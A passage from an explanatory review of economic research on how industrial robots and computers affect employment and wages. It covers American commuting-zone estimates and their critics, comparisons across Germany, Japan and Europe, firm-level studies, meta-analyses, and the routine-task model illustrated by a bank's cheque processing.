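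The same division gives a fall in hourly wages of 0.77%. The standard errors are 0.09 for employment and 0.15 for wages, so neither result is likely to be due to chance. The American figures are rougher than the European ones because the IFR did not break down American robots by industry until 2004. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore scale up the changes between 2004 and 2007 to cover fourteen years. Filling the gap by a different method changes the employment estimate only slightly, to 0.40.

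A fall of 0.39 percentage points means 3.9 fewer people in work per thousand people. The corresponding increase in robots is one per thousand workers, or about 0.6 per thousand people. Dividing 3.9 by 0.6 gives 6.5 jobs per robot, which the paper reports as about six.

This number depends on the period. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extend the comparison to 2014, the employment effect drops to 0.25 points, or about four jobs per robot, while the wage effect grows to 1.13%. They suggest that wages kept falling in the affected zones, which brought back some employment. If so, robots may do more lasting damage to pay than to the number of jobs, although the longer period also includes the recession they wanted to avoid.

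### Who lost work

The job losses in manufacturing were in the industries with the most robots, including cars, electronics, metals, plastics and food. There was no significant effect in other factories. The workers who lost jobs were mostly machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials. This pattern is good evidence of displacement, because robots do the same tasks as these workers.

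Yet only about a third of the lost jobs, or roughly two of the six lost per robot, were in factories. Of the 0.45-point fall associated with European-based exposure, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 0.16 points to manufacturing and the rest to businesses that serve local customers, such as shops, builders and hairdressers. These businesses needed fewer staff because people in the area had less to spend, not because robots took over the work.

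In *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, an article from the business school MIT Sloan, Acemoglu told Brown that the damage also spreads when displaced factory workers take some jobs that would have gone to lower-paid people. This helps explain why both men and women were affected. The employment ratio fell by 0.57 points for men, mostly through factory jobs, and by 0.34 for women, mostly through jobs outside manufacturing.

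Employment fell for people at every level of education up to a bachelor's or professional degree. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised to find no gain for people with master's degrees or doctorates. If robots made highly educated workers more valuable, as many computing tools are supposed to, they should have gained. Either robots don't help them much, or the fall in local spending cancelled out the benefit. Wages fell mainly in the bottom third of the pay scale, but among people without a college degree they fell almost all the way to the top of the scale.

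About three-quarters of the additional people without work stopped looking for a job, and a quarter counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate misses most of the effect. More people claimed retirement and disability benefits. Some people may have moved away, but the estimates of migration are imprecise and only about a quarter as large as the change in employment.

### Could something else explain the losses?

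Using European adoption doesn't rule out a shock that hit the same industries on both continents, so Acemoglu and Restrepo offer several further checks.

Across the 19 industries, those that adopted more robots increased their value added faster while reducing employment. Falling demand for an industry's products would explain the lost jobs but not the growth in value added, whereas machines taking over tasks would explain both. One more robot per thousand workers was also associated with a 0.8-percentage-point drop in labour's share of the industry's income between 1992 and 2007. Nineteen industries are a small sample, though, and this comparison has no instrumental variable.

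The check on earlier trends works better here than in the study of 37 countries because it goes back to 1970, when there were very few robots. The estimated link between exposure and employment is almost zero for 1970 to 1990 (+0.006 points, with a standard error of 0.070), compared with −0.448 for the later period. These estimates give more weight to zones with more people. When every zone counts equally, the earlier estimate is −0.22, which is less reassuring, but its standard error is 0.15, so it could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for each zone's earlier change in employment barely alters the later estimates, whether weighted or not.

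The car industry is the most serious difficulty in isolating the effect of robots. Differences in its share of local employment explain 67% of the variation in exposure to robots between zones, and seven of the ten most exposed zones are in Michigan. Estimates of the effect of robots could easily pick up other changes in areas that depend on car making.

Dropping the ten most exposed zones makes the estimated loss larger, at 0.57 points, but less precise. Acemoglu and Restrepo also split exposure into robots in the car industry and robots everywhere else, and estimate the two effects together. The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, using the European-based measure, with standard errors in brackets:

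| Outcome and method | Robots in the car industry | Robots in other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Employment ratio, 1990–2007 (points) | −0.46 (0.07) | −0.37 (0.12) |
| Employment ratio, 1990s and 2000s as separate periods (points) | −0.57 (0.05) | −0.45 (0.18) |
| Hourly wages, 1990–2007 (%) | −0.91 (0.12) | −0.72 (0.33) |
| Hourly wages, 1990s and 2000s as separate periods (%) | −1.49 (0.14) | −1.14 (0.74) |

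The effects on employment are similar, and the effect outside the car industry is clearly negative by both methods. The evidence on wages outside the car industry is weaker, and the last estimate could be zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo can't reject that robots have the same effect in both groups of industries, but the standard errors are so large that the effects could also differ by quite a lot. The split is therefore evidence against the claim that the whole result comes from the car industry, although most of the precision still comes from that industry.

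Foreign competition could also have hurt car towns while carmakers were buying robots. The estimates stay much the same after adjusting for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea, which all have large car industries. They also change little when each zone is allowed its own long-term trend, so that the comparison is only whether employment fell faster in the decade when robots arrived faster.

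A related worry is that the 722 zones are not independent pieces of evidence, because they are different mixtures of the same 19 industries. An unexpected shock to carmakers, for example, would affect every car town at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculate the standard errors to allow for this and find no systematic difference. Overall, there is strong evidence that places that gained more robots lost jobs relative to places that gained fewer, and the main alternative explanations don't account for this.

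### From local losses to a national figure

The local estimate measures a difference between zones, which is compatible with very different national outcomes. Suppose a country has two zones with equal populations and only one of them gets robots. The table shows four invented cases, with changes in the employment ratio in percentage points:

| Zone with robots | Zone without robots | Difference between zones | Whole country |
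|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

Comparing the two zones gives −0.4 in every case. In the first case, the robot-using factory takes customers from its competitor in the other zone, so both zones lose jobs. In the last, the other zone gains so much from cheaper goods that national employment rises. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how the robots affected the zone without them, and they can't learn this by comparing the two zones.

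Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate the national effect in three stages, using a version of their task model in which commuting zones trade with one another.

Most of the model's numbers come from other research, including the 30% cost saving and the three workers per robot. The model also assumes that people who receive an extra dollar work less, and so earn about ten cents less.

Acemoglu and Restrepo choose the model's two remaining numbers so that it reproduces the local estimates of 0.39 points and 0.77%. One is how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages, and the other is how quickly robots get more expensive as firms in a zone demand more of them.

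Finally, they use the completed model to estimate the effect of robots spreading across the whole country. Cheaper goods benefit buyers everywhere, and robot owners in every zone receive profits and spend them. These gains offset about half the local loss. One more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The fall in employment amounts to about 400,000 jobs for 120,000 robots, or 3.3 per robot. In the same calculation, income from capital rises by 1.87%, so the country as a whole gets richer even though workers lose.

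The answer depends on more than the chosen numbers. The model also assumes that:

- goods move between zones at no cost;
- the country's total stock of other capital does not grow in response to robots;
- nobody creates new tasks for the displaced workers;
- wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one.

The national loss would probably be smaller if the model allowed capital to grow or new tasks to be created, especially over a longer period. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that reasonable changes to the model's parameters don't alter the result much, but these checks don't test the model's structure. They advise more caution about the national estimates than about the local ones.

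### The Economic Policy Institute's objection

The national figure had already drawn criticism when it appeared in a 2017 draft. *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (Mishel and Bivens, 2017), a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts the comparison between commuting zones and calls the local estimates "high-quality". It objects to what journalists, and to some extent the economists, inferred from them.

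One objection is that robots are only "one sliver of automation". Firms spend far more on computers and software, for which Acemoglu and Restrepo find no comparable job losses, so the robot result isn't evidence that automation as a whole reduces employment. The objection is right, because the definition of a robot is so narrow, but it doesn't cast doubt on the result for robots.

Mishel and Bivens also argue that the losses are small. In their 2017 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that robots eliminated between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs over 17 years. Even the higher figure is only about 40,000 a year, or around 2% of the net jobs the country was adding annually at the time of the critique. Mishel and Bivens calculate from the draft's figures that Chinese imports eliminated four times as many jobs a year as robots between 1999 and 2007. In the published version, Acemoglu and Restrepo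 make a similar comparison for local employment over the whole period from 1990 and find that imports had about 2.5 times the effect of robots.

Their main criticism is that the national number comes from the model and not from data. The model assumes full employment in both 1990 and 2007, which rules out the possibility that weak spending held employment down. It also assumes competitive labour markets, in which unions have no influence on pay. If robots eliminated unionised jobs and unions lost bargaining power as a result, wages would fall partly because of the weaker unions, but the model would treat the whole fall as evidence of how workers and employers respond to wages. Because Acemoglu and Restrepo use the local wage estimate to complete the model, this mistake would carry over into the national figure.

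Mishel and Bivens also point out that the model conflicts with the evidence. In a market where wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it, robots shouldn't cause unemployment, yet the local data show that they did. This criticism is fair, but it leaves open whether the true national loss is smaller or larger than the estimate. The critics acknowledge that it could be larger. If robots shift income from workers to wealthy owners who save more of it, total spending may fall and eliminate more jobs.

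Their historical argument is weaker. They argue that decades of automation have not produced ever-rising unemployment, and that American unemployment fell from 10% to below 5% after 2009. Unemployment figures can rule out a collapse in employment, which nobody in this dispute estimated. But a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the share of the population with jobs over fourteen years would be too small to see among swings of that size, particularly if most of the people affected stopped looking for work.

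Acemoglu and Restrepo do not cite the critique in the published study, but they draw more modest conclusions than in the draft. Their preferred estimate of the national fall in the employment ratio dropped from 0.34 to 0.2 points, and they describe the jobs lost so far as limited because the country has relatively few robots. Acemoglu's public comments are similar. In an article republished as Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*, he says the findings do not support the view that robots will take all jobs, but that automation is "a real force to be grappled with". MIT News quotes him telling Politico that robots may have reduced American employment by half a percent, and that the effect on inequality has been far more important.

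The two sides therefore disagree less than later accounts suggest. *American workers need lots and lots of robots*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, calls the think tank's report a convincing rebuttal of the finding that robots reduce employment in particular industries and places. But Mishel and Bivens accept that finding. They reject the step from local losses to a national total, for which the evidence is much weaker. The local comparison can't produce a national total without a model, and a different model could give a different answer.

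American workplaces have also acquired many more robots since the years these estimates cover. The Century Foundation, another think tank, reports an increase from 0.75 robots per thousand workers in 2009 to 1.81 in 2017. Its 2009 figure is well below the 1.4 that Acemoglu and Restrepo report for the late 2000s, so the growth is more informative than the levels. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that employment and wages may respond differently once robots are widespread, so multiplying today's number of robots by 3.3 would not give a reliable count of the jobs lost.

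## Why robots did not reduce total employment everywhere

American evidence shows that places with more robots lost jobs relative to places with fewer. Studies of other rich countries use similar data and methods but often find no such loss, even where robots clearly took over factory work.

### Seventeen countries

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels 2018) was an early and influential comparison across countries. Its data cover 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, and each observation is one industry in one country, such as metalworking in Italy. The average number of robots per million hours worked rose from 0.58 to 1.48 over these years, mostly because robots became cheaper. According to an earlier version of the study (Graetz and Michaels 2015), robot prices in six large economies halved between 1990 and 2005, and fell by about four-fifths after adjusting for better quality.

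"Robots at Work", by Graetz and Michaels, tests whether industries that added robots faster also had faster growth in productivity and hours worked. It controls for country-wide and industry-wide trends and uses the same instrumental variable as de Vries and colleagues, which predicts robot adoption from the jobs an industry had in 1980. It estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour, which was 2%. Robots also lowered the prices of the industries' products. They did not significantly reduce total employment, but they did reduce the share of workers who were low-skilled.

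The finding that robots did not significantly reduce total employment is compatible with a modest loss. In the 2015 version, some of the estimates for total hours are negative and close to significant. Low-skilled workers lost hours, middle-skilled workers lost somewhat fewer, and highly skilled workers saw no change, so the total should have fallen a little. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large loss in these industries than against a small one. It also can't detect effects on a country as a whole, such as a rise or fall in everyone's spending, because it removes each country's overall trend.

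Two papers cast doubt on the productivity result. *Robots at Work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2021) shows that the study's main findings depend heavily on which industries are in the sample, and recommends comparing only manufacturing and mining. *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) combines more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and finds at best a small boost, along with strong signs that positive results are more likely to be published. Higher productivity is supposed to make up for the jobs robots displace, so if the gains were small, something else has to explain why employment held up.

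### Germany: fewer factory jobs, more service jobs

Germany is a good place to look for job losses because it has far more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applies Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. The average region's predicted exposure rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers. The most exposed region was Wolfsburg, the home of Volkswagen. Social security records let the researchers follow individual workers from job to job, which Acemoglu and Restrepo could not do in their American study.

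By one estimate, each additional robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and added about 2.0 jobs in the rest of the local economy, a net gain of 0.3. The net figure has a standard error of 1.1 or 2.2, depending on the method, so the true effect could easily be zero or a small loss. But a loss of six jobs per robot, as in American commuting zones, is very unlikely even with the larger standard error.

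The separate figures for manufacturing and services are less certain. Each is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero under the method that allows for shocks to a whole industry. The fall in manufacturing employment looks more convincing because factory jobs had previously grown faster in the regions that later got more robots.

Factories lost a similar number of jobs per robot in both countries, roughly two in the United States and 1.7 in Germany. But American shops, builders and other local businesses also lost about four jobs per robot, whereas German businesses outside manufacturing gained two. Factory job losses are therefore a poor guide to what will happen to total employment.

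Almost all of the German gain was in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security, and hardly any was in restaurants or hairdressing. Factories that produced more may have needed more of these services. Some of the jobs may also have been reclassified rather than created. If a car plant replaces a cleaner on its own payroll with one employed by a contractor, the statistics show one fewer manufacturing job and one more service job, but total employment is unchanged. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that automation and outsourcing may be connected, but they do not measure how much of the gain comes from outsourcing.

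### Who adjusted in Germany

The workers who lost factory jobs mostly did not move into the new service jobs. The table breaks down the effect of one more robot per thousand workers by where people were in 1994, as a percentage of each sector's employment in that year:

| Where the 2014 workforce was in 1994 | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| At the same plant | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| In the same sector, at a different plant | −0.25 | −0.04 |
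| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| In the other sector, same region | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| In a different region | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Not employed | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

Robots made existing factory workers more likely to stay at their original plant. About three-quarters of this effect came from people who changed occupation within the plant, typically to better-paid and less routine work. Workers who left had more trouble finding another manufacturing job. Average earnings hardly changed because gains for those who stayed offset significant losses for those who had to leave.

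Young people bore most of the adjustment, because factories hired fewer of them and they started their careers in services instead. They also changed their education. In regions with more robots, the share of workers under 30 with a university degree grew faster, and the share with an apprenticeship grew more slowly or fell. Young people may not have been worse off, since the jobs they took were less routine.

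The table also shows why the German result is not a national total. Nearly 30% of the gain outside manufacturing came from people who were in other regions in 1994. If they would have worked anyway, their moves only shifted employment from one region to another.

### Japan: cheaper robots and more jobs

In Japan, robots seem to have increased employment in the industries that used them. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) study the years from 1978 to 2017 in *Robots and Employment*, using data on how many robots firms bought and what they paid for them.

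Robot prices fell at different rates for different jobs, and industries use different kinds of robots. If welding robots become cheaper faster than assembly robots, an industry that mostly welds gets a bigger price cut than one that mostly assembles. The researchers use these differences to see what happens when robots get cheaper for reasons that have little to do with the industry buying them. Industries with larger price cuts bought more robots and employed more people, because they became more productive and expanded production.

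In a 2020 version of the study, a 1% increase in robots caused by lower prices raised employment by 0.28%, according to ITIF (2021), an American technology-policy think tank. At that rate, an industry that bought 10% more robots because prices fell would have employed about 2.8% more people.

This estimate is for industries, so it includes jobs lost at competing Japanese firms in the same industry but not jobs lost in other industries or abroad. A regional study by some of the same researchers, Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019), finds more manufacturing employment in regions with more robots, but no clear relationship between robots and total employment. Japan is also an unusual case because it adopted robots very early and made them at home, as an article from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, points out. Some of the money that Japanese factories spent on robots therefore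 paid Japanese workers to build them.

### Europe: different decades and different countries

*The labour market impact of robotisation in Europe* (Antón, Klenert and colleagues, 2020), a study of EU regions from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds that robots had mostly small negative effects on employment between 1995 and 2005, and mostly positive ones between 2005 and 2015. The size and even the direction of the effect change with the countries included and the estimation method. The researchers can roughly reproduce the job losses that Bruegel's study found in six EU countries, so the two studies disagree more because of the period and countries they cover than because of their data.

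Chen and Frey (2021), in *Automation and Adjustment in Europe*, estimate the effects of robots separately for nine countries through 2007. The estimated effect on manufacturing jobs is negative in all nine, though some estimates are imprecise. Robots significantly reduced total employment only in Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the local employment ratio by 0.42 percentage points in Italy (close to the American figure), 0.94 in the United Kingdom and 3.22 in Norway.

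The Norwegian estimate is hard to believe because it implies that one robot eliminates more than 50 jobs, if about 60% of the population works. Chen and Frey suggest that each robot had a large effect because Norway and the United Kingdom had so few. But the estimates seem at least as likely to reflect other problems in the industrial areas of countries where robots were too rare to affect employment much.

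Not all European research finds manufacturing job losses either. Antón and colleagues cite their earlier study, which compares industries rather than regions and often finds that robots raised manufacturing employment up to 2015.

*The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2022) gives the most favourable European estimate. It covers 16 countries from 2000 to 2017 and finds that robots made employed people less likely to become unemployed and unemployed people slightly more likely to find work. It calculates that the growth in robots between 2004 and 2017 raised employment by 1–2% of the working-age population.

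Bachmann and colleagues' calculation leaves out everyone who moved into or out of the labour force. In the United States, about three-quarters of the additional people without work had stopped looking for it, and in Germany robots mainly affected young people who were just starting work. A study that counts only moves between employment and unemployment would miss most of both effects. This may also be why Bachmann and colleagues find that young workers generally benefited and older workers lost out, whereas in Germany most of the adjustment fell on the young.

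### Firms that adopt robots and their competitors

Firms that buy robots usually hire more people afterwards. *Will robot replace workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024) reviews studies that find this in Spain, France and the Netherlands. *Anatomy of Automation* (Baksy, Chandler and Lambert, 2025) follows UK manufacturing plants from 2005 to 2023 and finds that employment at plants that adopted robots or computer-controlled machine tools for the first time grew by 6–9% relative to other plants in the same industry.

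Acemoglu and Restrepo studied French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Firms that were quick to adopt robots became more productive and hired more workers, but their competitors shrank and total employment fell (Dizikes, 2020, *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*). According to Guarascio and colleagues, a 20% increase in robot adoption reduced an industry's employment by about 3.2%.

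A study of robot buyers leaves out their competitors' losses, as in the earlier example of Firms A and B. It may also exaggerate the buyers' gains. Suppose a plant with robots increases its employment by 4% because it takes customers from an equally large plant nearby, which cuts its employment by 4%. Comparing the two would suggest that robots raised employment by 8%, although the buyer grew by only 4% and total employment did not change.

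Studies of firms that adopt robots can also miss positive effects. In Germany, many of the new jobs were at firms that supply services to factories, and a study of the factories alone would leave them out. The net effect on employment could therefore be better or worse than the effect at adopting firms, and data on those firms alone can't show which.

Selection is another problem, because the firms that bought robots were already doing well. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* reports that only 8.22% of German manufacturing plants used robots, and that these plants were larger, more productive and more likely to export than the rest. They might well have grown faster than other plants even without robots. Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same plant before and after it buys robots, but they can't remove it. A plant that wins a large order may buy robots and hire staff in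 the same year, which would make it look as if the robots created the jobs.

Studies of the same country can disagree. Guarascio and colleagues contrast the French industry losses with another French study, which links robots to more jobs for both skilled and unskilled workers. They also describe research by Benmelech and Zator, which finds that employment grew at German firms that use robots but fell slightly across the industries and regions most exposed to automation. That decline is hard to reconcile with Dauth and colleagues' result for Germany.

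### What the studies show on average

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and looks for reasons why they differ. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combines 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies and finds that the overall relationship is minimal. The effects are more negative in the United States, in manufacturing and for middle-skilled occupations. In the 2024 version of the paper, the average effect is negative and statistically significant but close to zero. Tier's master's thesis, *A meta-analysis of the effect of robotics upon labour employment*, uses 2,438 estimates from 32 studies and finds no clear relationship.

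The results for pay are similar. *Robots and wages* (2025) combines 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and finds an average effect close to zero. It also finds that researchers studying the United States tend to select negative results, so the difference between America and other countries may be somewhat smaller than the published wage estimates suggest. Tier finds no such bias in the research on employment.

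An average of this kind is difficult to interpret because it combines studies of single firms with studies of whole industries and regions. The same robots can add jobs at the firm that buys them while its industry loses jobs, so adding more studies of robot buyers would make the average more positive even if nothing in the labour market had changed. Guarascio and colleagues also point out that many studies use the same method and even the same instrumental variable. A flaw in that method would therefore affect much of the literature.

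The meta-analyses are good evidence against the idea that robots have caused large job losses everywhere, but they can't show that robots are harmless in a given country. The evidence for emerging economies is contradictory. Among the studies that Antón and colleagues review, one finds that robots reduced employment especially in developing countries, and another finds no effect in those countries.

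### Why countries differ

A factory that sells abroad can take customers from foreign competitors, so some of the lost jobs can be in other countries. In the model that Graetz and Michaels use, cheaper robots raise employment in an industry if buyers switch to its products more readily than its firms switch from workers to robots. Buyers can switch between German and American cars more easily than between cars and buildings, so an exporting industry has a better chance of keeping its workers.

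The German results fit this explanation. Robots in the car industry, which exports heavily, account for the new service jobs, although they reduced factory employment about as much as robots in other industries did. Dauth and colleagues suggest that trade made the productivity gains larger, but they don't test this directly. *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* comes closer to testing it. It finds that robots replace more workers in countries with weaker innovation systems, meaning the institutions that help firms develop and use new technology. In countries with stronger systems, robots raise productivity more, which improves the trade balance and increases domestic production.

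If exports explain why robots did not reduce total employment in Germany, other countries can't all achieve the same result, because some of one country's extra sales are taken from other countries. Guarascio and colleagues cite studies in which robots in the United States reduced employment in parts of Mexico and Colombia.

Bachmann and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether labour costs explain why robots affected employment differently across countries. They check whether the effect varies with each country's labour costs in 2004. Robots raised employment most in countries with low or average labour costs, but at very low or very high costs they had no effect on hiring or reduced it. Labour costs may help explain differences between, say, Poland and Belgium, but they are less useful for explaining why Germany and the United States differ, since workers are expensive in both.

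**Ageing and labour shortages.** A robot displaces nobody if it does work that a firm can't find anyone to do. ITIF suggests that Japan's post-war labour shortage created strong demand for robots, and Benmelech and Zator also treat robots as a response to shortages. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service sector* (2021) describes a related study of Japanese nursing homes, where the robots help carers and are not industrial robots. The study uses differences in local subsidies to estimate the robots' effect. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses, but all the additional staff were non-regular employees, who in Japan mostly have part-time or temporary contracts. These findings make the explanation plausible, but they don't test whether robots eliminate fewer jobs in countries with older populations than in those with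 younger ones.

Where unions or job protection make it hard to dismiss workers, firms have a reason to retrain them. Dauth and colleagues find that robots increased the number of workers who stayed at their plant by twice as much in German regions with strong unions as in regions with weak ones. For each additional robot per thousand workers, manufacturing employment fell by 0.26% in the regions with strong unions and by 0.75% in those with weak unions. The standard errors are so large that this difference in employment could be due to chance, and the regions may also differ in other ways.

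Keeping factory workers employed could also protect jobs outside the factory. Dauth and colleagues note that robots did not cause mass layoffs in Germany. Workers who kept their wages could keep spending them locally, whereas in American commuting zones the fall in spending accounted for many of the lost jobs. This would explain why similar factory losses had such different consequences, but nobody has yet separated this effect from Germany's other advantages.

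Comparisons between countries give less support to the idea that strong labour market institutions prevented job losses. Bachmann and colleagues find that robots had a larger effect on job separations and a smaller one on hiring where unions covered more workers, and also where job protection was weaker, so unions and legal protection seem to have opposite effects. Chen and Frey point out that Norway had significant job losses while Denmark and Sweden had none, although all three countries have similar labour market institutions.

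The first robots a country installs may affect employment differently from later ones. Graetz and Michaels find that each further increase in robots brings a smaller gain in productivity. By itself, this should make early robots better for jobs than later ones, because larger cost savings lead to lower prices and more production. Yet Chen and Frey use the same finding to explain why job losses were largest in countries with few robots. Their explanation requires each early robot to displace many more workers than each later one, which their study doesn't show.

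The change in Europe from small losses before 2005 to gains afterwards is inconclusive because the second decade also included a deep recession and an uneven recovery, and countries with many robots, such as Germany, fared better than most. The estimated effect on American employment also shrinks when the period is extended to 2014, but the estimated wage losses grow.

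## How computers replace some tasks and assist others

When a factory installs robots, researchers know roughly which workers to study. They learn much less from a purchase of computers, because firms can use computers either to replace workers or to assist them. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gives the standard explanation of both effects, in which computers take over routine tasks and raise demand for people who use the results to do non-routine tasks.

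### What happens when computing gets cheaper

Autor and his co-authors describe the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards, as arguably the first digital computer. The computers they studied also needed explicit instructions, which people can't write for things they do without knowing how they do them, such as recognising a face. The table shows what the three economists expected computers to do to each kind of work, given the technology of the time:

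| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation | Replace workers |
| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace workers |
| Non-routine analytic | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis | Assist workers |
| Non-routine interactive | Selling, managing people | Assist workers |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little of either |

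Their model leaves out non-routine manual tasks and describes production as

*Q = (L<sub>R</sub> + C)<sup>1−β</sup> × L<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>*

Here Q is output, L<sub>R</sub> is routine work done by people, C is computer capital, L<sub>N</sub> is non-routine work, and β (beta) is the share of costs that goes to non-routine work. The plus sign means a computer can fully replace a person in a routine task. The multiplication means production needs both kinds of work, and more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a lawyer can write a better brief with a complete search of past cases.

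Employers won't pay a person more for a routine task than a computer would cost, so when the price of computing falls, pay for routine work falls by the same percentage. Firms then use more routine work, and computers do all of the increase. This makes non-routine work more valuable and raises its pay, so some workers switch to it. If β is 0.5 and the price of computing halves, pay for routine work also halves, firms use four times as much routine work for each unit of non-routine work, and pay for non-routine work doubles.

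The model can't predict whether computers reduce total employment, because everyone in it works a fixed amount and chooses only between the two kinds of task. A typist whose pay halves either becomes an analyst or keeps typing for less, but never becomes unemployed.

The model also treats routine manual and routine cognitive work alike. Autor and colleagues give moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line, a job for a robot, as one example of a routine task. In the equation, C could stand for welding robots as easily as for payroll software, and cheap welding would make car designers more valuable just as cheap calculation makes accountants more valuable. The distinction between manual and cognitive work therefore can't be the whole difference between robots and ICT. A more likely difference is that people in many non-routine jobs can directly use the information computers produce,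 while few can use the welded car bodies robots produce.

### American jobs from 1960 to 1998

To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined census and survey data on Americans' occupations with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which government examiners rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations. They used the need for mathematics, for example, to measure non-routine analytic work and finger dexterity to measure routine manual work. They then ranked jobs on each measure relative to the jobs of 1960, so the average in that year is always 50. The later averages were:

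| Kind of task | 1970 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine manual | 46.2 | 41.3 |

Both kinds of routine work increased during the 1960s, before most firms had computers. From the 1970s onwards, the industries where computer use spread fastest generally shifted most from routine work to analytic and interactive work. This pattern doesn't seem to continue an older trend, because there was no significant link between these industries' later use of computers and changes in their tasks during the 1960s. It also appears among men and women separately and among workers with the same level of education, so the arrival of more women and graduates can't fully explain it.

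The evidence is weaker for manual work. Examiners re-rated many occupations between 1977 and 1991, which shows how tasks changed within occupations. Those that computerised faster lost routine cognitive tasks and gained non-routine ones, but their routine manual tasks changed no differently from those in other occupations. This may be because a machine that takes over an assembler's main task eliminates the job, while a secretary whose typing is automated still has other work. The results also depend somewhat on the choice of ratings. With a broader measure of routine cognitive work, its link with computerisation is significant only in the 1990s.

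Autor and colleagues calculate how much of the growth in demand for graduates, relative to other workers, computerisation can explain. They estimate how many graduates each mix of tasks requires, then apply this to the task changes that computerisation predicts. Their headline figure is 60% of the shift towards graduates between 1970 and 1998. If they count only movements between occupations, the figure falls to 20–25%. If they also count changes within occupations, computerisation explains 60–90% of the shift since 1980. The 2001 version of the study by Autor, Levy and Murnane gave 30–40% for all task changes over the whole period. They call the later calculation illustrative, partly because firms may buy computers in response to changes in their work. Computers probably explain a substantial part of the shift, but these methods can't measure it precisely.

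### Cheque processing at one bank

In *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a Boston Fed article, the same three economists studied the computerisation of an office at Cabot Bank, then one of America's twenty largest banks. In 1994, the bank began photographing cheques and using software to read the amounts. One department processed ordinary deposits, and another dealt with problem cheques, such as those written on closed accounts.

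| Office task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | Operators keyed in the amount on every cheque | Software read about 57% of the amounts, and people keyed in the rest |
| Filing | Clerks searched boxes for paper cheques | Clerks called up images on a screen |
| Bookkeeping | Operators checked totals and traced errors | Computers checked totals, and people traced errors |
| Analysis | Different clerks handled overdrafts, stopped payments and signatures | One clerk handled every problem on an account |
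| Management | 20% of staff in the problem-cheque department supervised others or worked with some independence | 35% did |

Searching for paper and checking totals largely disappeared, typing shrank, and analysis and management grew. The bank also created a job for "image balancers", who traced errors on a screen. Most of the former machine operators learned this job after 36 hours of classroom training and two weeks of support. Image balancers earned $11 an hour, about 10% more than the operators had. People still had to remove staples and turn the cheques to face the same way, which was simple for a person but hard to automate. This work paid $9.51 an hour, about 5% less than the operators had earned.

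The deposit department went from 67 to 53 workers per million cheques, but the bank laid nobody off because it was buying other banks and had more cheques to process. The problem-cheque department went from 650 to 470 workers for the same daily workload, and almost all the lost positions had belonged to people with only a high-school education. But 120 of the 180 positions were cut before the new technology was in use, when managers reorganised the work by customer account. They had planned the reorganisation with the technology in mind, so it's hard to decide how many of the losses to attribute to computers.

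Managers at one bank used the same technology to split the operators' job into several narrower ones in the deposit department and to combine narrow jobs into broader ones in the problem-cheque department. They then began recruiting graduates for the broader jobs. Some other banks bought the same technology but kept these jobs narrow. The jobs that remain therefore depend both on which tasks a computer can do and on how managers bundle the rest.

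The boundary between routine and non-routine work was already moving in 2003. Autor and colleagues' study from that year lists reading a scrawled cheque as non-routine, although Cabot's software could already read some handwritten amounts.

### Middle-skilled workers and job polarisation

If computers take over routine office work, clerks should lose out more than managers or cleaners. Employment in middle-skilled jobs then falls relative to employment in high-skilled and low-skilled jobs, a pattern economists call job polarisation.

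In *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?* (2010, final version published in 2014), Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen look for this pattern in eleven rich countries between 1980 and 2004. They group workers by education and measure demand for each group by its share of an industry's total pay. Most people in the middle group finished secondary school or have some further training but no degree. ICT intensity is an industry's ICT capital divided by its value added.

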